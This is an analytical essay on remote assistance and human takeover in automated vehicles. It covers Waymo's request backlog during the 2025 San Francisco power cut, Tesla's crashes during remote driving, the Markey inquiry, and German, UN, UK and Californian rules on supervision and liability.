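On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers all stop and take turns, but a car may ask a remote assistant to confirm that this is right. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that requests for confirmation spiked. The backlog delayed some answers, which added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

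In this account, late answers held up traffic, so at least some cars must have been waiting for permission to proceed, even though no assistant was driving them. For those cars, remote assistance was more than the extra check Waymo later described.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Hiring more assistants could reduce late answers, but it does not help a car that cannot reach any of them. Waymo says that a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. In its account of the power cut, Waymo mentions the backlog but not the mobile networks, and does not say how many cars stopped or for how long. It is therefore unclear how many were waiting for an answer, had lost their connection or were stuck in traffic.

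Waymo eventually paused its service and had the cars pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. They became a problem when a large power cut affected hundreds of junctions and a much bigger fleet.

### Why a staff sized for the average falls behind

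An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose ten assistants serve a city and take 30 seconds on average to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, cars send 12 requests a minute. The waiting times below come from a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another.

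| Requests per minute | Share of capacity | Waiting time before an assistant is free |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 60% | Less than 1 second on average |
| 18 | 90% | About 20 seconds on average |
| 30 | 150% | Keeps growing, as 10 more cars join the queue every minute |

If 30 requests a minute arrive for 20 minutes, 200 cars will be waiting by the end, and the next car to ask will wait 10 minutes. Even if requests then fall back to 12 a minute, the assistants can reduce the queue by only 8 cars a minute, so they need another 25 minutes to clear it.

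The average rate for the whole day rises only from 12 requests a minute to 12.25. A manager who planned from daily averages would see assistants with plenty of spare time before and after the event. Doubling the staff to 20 would prevent this backlog, but all 20 would be idle an average of 70 percent of the time on an ordinary day.

On most days, cars' requests for help are largely unrelated, so a busy moment on one street is offset by a quiet one on another. During a power cut, many cars send requests at once, so the load no longer evens out. A company with remote assistants for several cities can reassign some of them to the affected city if enough of them have the right certification and the other cities are quiet.

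A real queue would differ from the example in two ways. A waiting car doesn't need to ask again, so the queue cannot grow beyond the number of cars. But a car waiting at a junction can block others, which then need help too. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, and that assistants might have to release particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately could answer the car at the back of a line while the one at the front is still waiting.

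Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This suits the problem well, because one fact about the electricity supply can replace thousands of separate questions to remote assistants. But it also removes a human check, so if the software misjudges a junction, an assistant may no longer get the chance to notice.

The remedy is also specific to power cuts, and a flood or an earthquake could raise different questions. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers requests to another centre. Limiting the fleet works whatever the cause, but only if the company acts early, because cars already on the road still need somewhere to go.

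The same calculation applies to school buses. Many load children at about the same time each morning, so asking two assistants about every bus would add to the workload when it may already be high. A car that waits until the stop arms fold doesn't need an assistant.

### When the remote human drives

Tesla, which also runs robotaxis in Austin, allows its remote staff to drive a car as well as advise it. In its letter to Markey, the company says an operator may drive the car only after trying every other option. The operator can take control only when the car is travelling at 3 km/h (2 mph) or less and cannot drive it faster than 16 km/h (10 mph). Tesla says it allows this so that the operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

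At least two of these interventions ended in a crash. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, citing TechCrunch's reading of NHTSA data, describes both. In July 2025 a safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over, increased the speed, and drove up the kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026 another operator drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 14 km/h (9 mph). Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers.

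The second crash happened below Tesla's speed limit for remote driving. The limit reduces the force of a collision but does not prevent one. At 14 km/h, a car travels 1.2 metres in 0.3 seconds, so if the video took that long to arrive, a barricade would be 1.2 metres closer than it appeared on the operator's screen. The braking command would also take time to reach the car. Tesla has not disclosed its actual delay, and nothing published shows that delay caused either crash. The operators may have misjudged the distance or pressed the wrong control.

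Shi and colleagues distinguish remote driving from remote assistance by how the vehicle's system processes the person's input. A remote driver's steering and braking largely bypass the software's planning, so the car needs a separate check to avoid a collision. Tesla says it limits speed and acceleration and verifies the connection before accepting commands. It does not say whether the car would brake for an obstacle the operator missed.

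The safety monitors could see the kerb and the barricade directly. Engadget does not report whether they tried to brake, or whether they thought responsibility had passed to the remote operator. A company that uses both a safety monitor and a remote operator should make it clear that the monitor can still stop the car.

Two crashes are not enough to judge how risky remote driving is, because Tesla has not published how often its operators drive. The alternative, leaving the car in a live lane until someone collects it, may also cause a collision. Waymo has developed a more limited tool for that situation, which lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 3 km/h with its steering at a fixed angle. The company told Markey that it had never used the tool outside training.

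### What the Senate inquiry found

Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026, and his office published its findings on 31 March. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles ask for help.

Waymo disclosed that it has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Roughly half work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, and only US staff handle collisions and other complex events. Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas. Its assistants in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence and receive training in the road rules of the places where the cars operate. Markey's office considers this inadequate because getting a Philippine licence does not require knowledge of American roads.

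The ratio of cars to assistants is hard to interpret without the number of requests. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants could give at most 140 answers a minute. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so that would be about one answer for every 4.5 km. The actual number of answers could be a small fraction of that maximum with the same ratio of cars to assistants.

The companies' delay figures cover only the time it takes to send data, not the time an assistant needs to read a question and reply.

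| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 milliseconds from US centres and 250 from overseas (medians) |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from vehicle to assistant; 80 in the other direction |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. For a stopped car waiting for advice, the extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines is small compared with the seconds an assistant takes to answer. The extra delay could matter if the scene changes while the assistant is deciding, though the software should then reject an outdated path.

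Overseas staff and slow connections are prominent in the inquiry's findings, but there is no evidence that either caused the wrong answer in Austin, which came from an assistant in Michigan. By Waymo's account, the delay in San Francisco came from a backlog of requests. The inquiry would have revealed more about both problems if the companies had disclosed how often assistants give wrong answers and how long cars wait at the busiest times. Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" could be accurate even if some cars waited many minutes during the power cut.

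Markey also asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Waymo declined, calling the information confidential. Aurora replied only that its assistants do not drive the lorries. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter of 26 March 2026, although both crashes with its remote operators at the controls had already happened. School Bus Fleet reports that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate further and is preparing legislation to regulate remote assistance.

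## Laws that say who decides: Germany, the United Nations rules and the United Kingdom

Germany has had a law on remote assistance since 2021, while Senator Markey was still preparing a bill on the subject in 2026. The German parliament added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act, covering Level 4 vehicles that drive without a driver in an approved operating area. Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the justice ministry's online text of the Act, includes amendments up to May 2026.

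### The German technical supervisor

Each of these vehicles must have a *technical supervisor*, a person who can authorise its manoeuvres and switch off its driving function. The supervisor does not steer and need not watch the trip, because the vehicle must handle normal driving without constant monitoring. Shi and colleagues classify authorising a manoeuvre as remote assistance and deactivating the system as remote intervention, so the German role combines the two.

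The implementing ordinance, Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets the qualifications for supervisors. A supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as vehicle or electrical engineering, training from the vehicle's manufacturer, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. More than three penalty points on the licence record disqualify a candidate. Supervisors may delegate work to people with three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. These people must train every year and pass a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns.

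Waymo requires much less of its assistants in the Philippines. An engineering degree should help someone judge whether a brake fault is serious, but it probably doesn't help them much to tell from a camera image whether a bus has its lights on.

### One blocked road under the German rules

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a driverless shuttle's lane, and the shuttle cannot pass without breaking a traffic rule by crossing a solid line. The shuttle must then enter a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on.

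The shuttle must next propose a way to continue, for example by crossing the line and returning to its lane after 20 metres. It must also send the supervisor enough data to judge the proposal, which here would include a view of the oncoming lane beyond the van. Meanwhile, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and find out why the shuttle stopped.

If the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety, the supervisor must release it. The shuttle then drives round the van by itself. If the van hides the oncoming lane, the supervisor cannot judge the risk and has no duty to release the manoeuvre, so the shuttle stays where it is. Unlike the Waymo assistant in Austin, who answered a factual question, a German supervisor has to approve a specific movement.

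If the software cannot work out a manoeuvre, the Act allows the supervisor to specify one, such as turning into a side street, which the vehicle carries out itself. The vehicle must check the specified manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger people. The supervisor and the passengers may each switch off the driving function at any time, and the vehicle must then bring itself to a safe stop.

Either the supervisor or the vehicle can therefore prevent a movement. If 2 in every 100 manoeuvres that supervisors chose were dangerous (an invented figure) and the vehicle's check missed one dangerous manoeuvre in ten, only 2 in every 1,000 chosen manoeuvres would be dangerous and still go ahead. This assumes that the supervisor's and the vehicle's errors are independent, which they may not be, because both rely on the same cameras.

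The Act requires the vehicle to request help early enough, but sections 1e and 1f set no time limit for the supervisor's answer. Those sections and the ordinance's section on supervisors also don't limit how many vehicles one supervisor may look after. A German fleet could therefore build up a backlog like Waymo's in San Francisco without its supervisors breaking a rule on response times.

### Leaving the safe stop

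A vehicle without conventional driving controls may leave a minimal risk condition only when the supervisor initiates it. The supervisor must first investigate what caused the stop and whether it was necessary, and document the result. If a defect caused the stop, a human must drive the vehicle until it is repaired. At walking pace, that person may drive it by remote control from outside, no more than six metres away.

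These rules resemble Koopman's recommendation, after the Cruise crash, to wait for human approval. They might not have prevented the dragging, though, because the car moved off before reaching a minimal risk condition. The strictest version also would not have covered the Cruise car, because it had conventional controls.

The ordinance makes an exception for a stopped vehicle that endangers the safety and flow of traffic. Staff must remove it from the road at once and investigate afterwards, using the stored data. This would suit a robotaxi that is blocking an ambulance. But the exception does not specifically address a person lying near the wheels, so only general duties to protect life apply in that case.

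Manufacturers must also give emergency crews a way to immobilise the automated functions after an accident, with a clear indication that they are off.

### Few vehicles, but clear rules on compensation

Hardly anyone has used these procedures in regular service. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, reports that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit on 27 April 2026. Many cities have trials, but the Act requires a supervisor to be physically present when driverless functions are tested. The trials therefore provide little evidence of how well a remote supervisor would judge a proposed manoeuvre.

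The rules on compensation are older and simpler. The vehicle's *keeper*, usually its owner or operator, is liable for harm the vehicle causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. A technical fault does not normally excuse the keeper, and the victim can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. For automated driving, parliament doubled the maximum compensation for personal injury to 10 million euros. The supervisor is liable only for a negligent or deliberate breach of duty.

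The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, these claims often fail because the software is complex and claimants have limited access to its data. A new EU directive, which member states must adopt into national law by 9 December 2026, defines software as a product and should make defects easier to prove.

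Remote driving has its own ordinance, which the government issued in 2025.

### The Level 3 driver in Germany

A Level 3 driver in Germany may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to resume driving. Section 1b of the Act requires the driver to take over without delay when the system prompts them to, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system are no longer met.

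The second case clearly applies when a motorway system is still on after the car has left the motorway. It is harder to apply to an error that triggers no warning. If the car fails to detect a stationary lorry on a clear day, the road, speed and weather may all still match the manufacturer's description. The driver would be wise to brake, but section 1b refers to the conditions of use and does not mention errors. A court might decide that an obvious malfunction ends those conditions, but the wording is open to dispute.

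In a civil claim, German law also presumes that the driver of a vehicle in a crash was at fault unless the driver shows that they took proper care. A driver who was legitimately reading an email when the car failed to detect the lorry would have to show that there had been no obvious sign that they needed to take over.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157

Unlike the German Act, UN Regulation No. 157 specifies a number of seconds for a Level 3 takeover. The regulation sets technical requirements for automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself along a motorway lane. Countries that apply it accept each other's approvals. The 2021 version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h.

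The car must issue a transition demand (a takeover request) before a planned event such as its motorway exit, early enough to stop in time if the driver does not respond. It must also issue one as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, or a failure that affects the system. A driver who leaves the seat or unfastens the belt also triggers a demand.

The car must monitor signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it cannot confirm at least two such signs within 30 seconds, it warns the driver, and after another 15 seconds it issues a transition demand. A driver may therefore watch a film but not sleep.

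During the demand, the car keeps driving and may slow down. It must make the signal more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car may begin a minimal risk manoeuvre ten seconds after the demand started, or sooner if there is a severe failure. It then switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s².

The table shows how far a car would travel if it kept its speed for ten seconds and then braked steadily at that rate.

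| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Braking distance | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 seconds |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 17 seconds |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 seconds |

Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, but the slowest drivers in the Southampton study needed 26 seconds. By the time such a driver took over, a car that had been travelling at 95 km/h would already have stopped, perhaps in a lane still open to traffic. The regulation still makes the driver's inaction much less dangerous than at Level 2, where a car can keep driving towards a hazard that neither it nor the driver has responded to.

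The ten seconds depend on the car detecting its own problem. A car that mistakes the edges of a gore for a lane, as Huang's Tesla apparently did, would not issue a demand "on detection" of missing lane markings. The regulation also requires the car to avoid certain collisions by itself, and the approval authority tests this, but no set of tests can include every scene that a car might misread.

Few drivers have relied on these rules. Germany has approved two systems under the regulation, one from Mercedes-Benz for speeds up to 95 km/h and one from BMW for speeds up to 60 km/h. Each cost about 6,000 euros extra. According to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, both companies announced in early 2026 that they would drop the systems from their flagship models because costs were high and demand was low.

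The United Nations body responsible for vehicle rules has also been drafting a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including driverless ones, and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. The draft would require manufacturers to present a documented argument that the system is safe and to monitor the system after approval. Monitoring could reveal silent errors that the approval tests missed.

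### The user-in-charge in the United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with the same handover through criminal law. It calls the person in the driving seat of an approved self-driving car the *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, that person is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If the car runs a red light, for example, the user-in-charge commits no offence. They are still responsible for other matters, such as insurance and whether children wear seat belts.

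After a transition demand, the immunity lasts until the end of a transition period. The Act leaves its length to the requirements for each approved system. Once the period ends, the person is legally responsible for the driving, whether or not they have touched the wheel. The car must still be able to deal safely with someone who does not respond, but a user who sleeps through the demand may face prosecution even if the car stops without hurting anyone.

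A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must take responsibility for how the approved car drives. The Act calls this company the *authorised self-driving entity*. If the car breaks traffic law, the regulator can fine the company, require changes or suspend the approval. The government must also set safety principles under which approved vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

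For vehicles with no user-in-charge, such as robotaxis, the Act provides for licensed operators, who have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. This responsibility is wider than the German supervisor's duties, most of which begin when the vehicle sends a signal. The Act does not specify how closely an operator must watch each vehicle, so the licensing rules will determine how much the difference matters in practice.

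The Act also creates two marketing offences. Businesses may not use certain protected terms for vehicles without approval, or promote a vehicle in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself safely without monitoring when it can't. The government consulted in 2025 on which terms to protect. If the final list includes "self-driving", Tesla will probably need another name in Britain for the product it sells in the United States as Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

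Most of this framework depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government brought forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026, but kept the second half of 2027 as its target for implementing the full Act. British courts have therefore had no chance to decide how the immunity works after a crash.

### Remote operators in the United States

The US has no federal limit on delays in remote assistance, so the more specific rules come from the states. Since 2018, California's DMV has required companies that test cars without a driver to keep a communication link to a remote operator, who must hold a licence for that class of vehicle.

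A California law passed in 2024 adds duties from 1 July 2026. Emergency crews near a driverless car must be able to speak to a remote human operator. If officials send the company an emergency message about an area, it must, within two minutes, direct its cars to leave or avoid that area. Police can also send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to fine.

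These requirements would help a crew that finds a robotaxi in its way. They don't specify how accurate assistants' answers must be, or how quickly assistants must answer when hundreds of cars send requests at once.

### Who is responsible for an error that the vehicle does not report

The laws differ most clearly when a vehicle makes an error and sends no signal.

| Rules | When the human must act | Who answers for a silent error |
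|---|---|---|
| Germany, technical supervisor | Mainly after a signal from the vehicle | The keeper compensates victims; the supervisor is liable only for a breach of duty |
| Germany, Level 3 driver | After a request, or when it is obvious that the conditions of use have ended | The keeper compensates victims; the driver may have to show proper care |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | After a transition demand | Left to national law |
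| United Kingdom, user-in-charge | By the end of the transition period | The company answers to the regulator for the driving; the user keeps their immunity |
| United Kingdom, no user-in-charge | When the operator detects a problem or should do so | The company and, for its oversight, the operator |

Suppose an approved Level 3 car drifts towards a barrier without demanding that the person in the driving seat take over, but that person notices in time to steer away. In Germany, they may have a duty to take over if the problem is obvious. In the United Kingdom, the user-in-charge appears to keep their immunity even if they do nothing, because the transition period never began. The Act does not require them to steer away, though they have every reason to do so for their own safety.

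The British approach gives the user a simpler rule, since nobody has to decide afterwards what a person who was reading should have noticed. It also puts more pressure on the company to make the car detect its own errors. The German approach may prevent some crashes in which the user happens to see the danger, but it leaves users less certain about when their duty begins.

In Germany, the supervisor of a driverless vehicle could notice on the cameras an error that the vehicle does not signal, and switch the system off. The Act allows the supervisor to do this at any time but specifically requires it only when the vehicle signals that it is necessary, so a supervisor who was not watching has not broken any rule.

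Germany instead tries to reduce silent errors before approval. The ordinance requires vehicles to monitor their own equipment and to recognise worn, missing and misleading lane markings. During testing, the authority may introduce faults or take the vehicle outside its intended operating area to check whether it detects the problem. These tests can show that a car detects a blocked camera, but they are less useful for unfamiliar scenes that the software misinterprets with high confidence, because the testers have to think of those scenes first.

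Records can help investigators find such errors later. In Germany, the keeper of a driverless vehicle must store data after a supervisor's intervention, a crash or near miss, an unexpected swerve or lane change, or a disruption to the vehicle's operation. The data include commands from outside and the connection delay. With such a record, investigators could have checked whether outdated pictures contributed to the wrong answer in Austin. But a vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb may not trigger a recording.

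Level 3 cars in Germany must record when the system was on and any takeover requests. These records can show whether a driver ignored a request, but other evidence is needed to establish whether the car should have issued one.

### Whether people assign blame as the laws do

Judges and juries also have to assign responsibility when both the person and the machine have erred. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) used short descriptions of crashes that killed a pedestrian to test how people do this. Their first study had 786 participants in the United States. In each description, one driver controlled the car while a second monitored it and could override the first. Each driver could be a human or a machine.

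In a "bad intervention", the first driver was on a safe course and the second steered into a pedestrian, who died. In a missed intervention, the first driver headed for a pedestrian and the second did nothing. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

| Arrangement | Bad intervention: human | Bad intervention: machine | Missed intervention: human | Missed intervention: machine |
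|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human monitors | 87 | 16 | 73 | 57 |
| Human drives, machine monitors | 19 | 84 | 78 | 53 |

When only one driver made an error, that driver received most of the blame, whether human or machine. When both erred, participants blamed the machine less than the human in both arrangements. The machine seems to have received less blame because a human was present, since when machines filled both roles, each received about 68 for a missed intervention. Participants had rated the human and the machine as about equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the difference.

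When a machine drives and a human monitors, the arrangement is closest to Level 2, although Awad and colleagues label it Level 3. The ratings for supervising drivers fit the outcomes of two court cases, which are too few to confirm the pattern. Prosecutors charged only the operator after the Tempe crash, and the *Benavides* jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver.

The British user-in-charge has no duty to monitor, so the closest comparison is the fully autonomous car in a second study, which had 779 participants. When that car hit a pedestrian, participants gave the car or its maker an average blame score of 76 and the person inside 33. This broadly supports moving responsibility to the company. But participants still put some blame on a person who had no part in the driving, so a user-in-charge with full immunity might face public anger after a fatal crash.

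When a transition demand expires, the user has failed to act and the car may have failed too. Participants would probably blame the user more in that case, which is consistent with the user's immunity ending then. If a German supervisor approved a dangerous manoeuvre that the software proposed, both would have erred, but the public might likewise focus on the supervisor. This is an extrapolation, because the study included no remote workers. The keeper's insurer would compensate German victims whoever was blamed.

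The researchers conclude that if juries tend to excuse the machine when a human has also erred, lawsuits will put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve it, and safety rules set in advance may have to supply more of that pressure. They point out that before the 1960s, American carmakers escaped much of the liability for crash injuries because people blamed the drivers. Rules on crash protection then forced carmakers to change their designs.

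The ratings come from people recruited through a paid online platform in 2017, before the Tempe crash and before robotaxis were common, so the pattern may have changed as people have become used to automated cars. It also may not apply to every kind of crash. A third study, in which the car had to hit either one person or five, found no significant difference between blame for humans and for machines after a missed intervention.

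Blame may also affect the decision to intervene. Participants rated a monitoring human's blame at 87 when a bad intervention caused a death and 73 when a failure to intervene did. A driver who mainly wanted to avoid blame might hesitate even when taking over is the better choice. The British immunity could make that driver more hesitant, since a user who takes over before any demand to do so becomes legally responsible for what the car does next.
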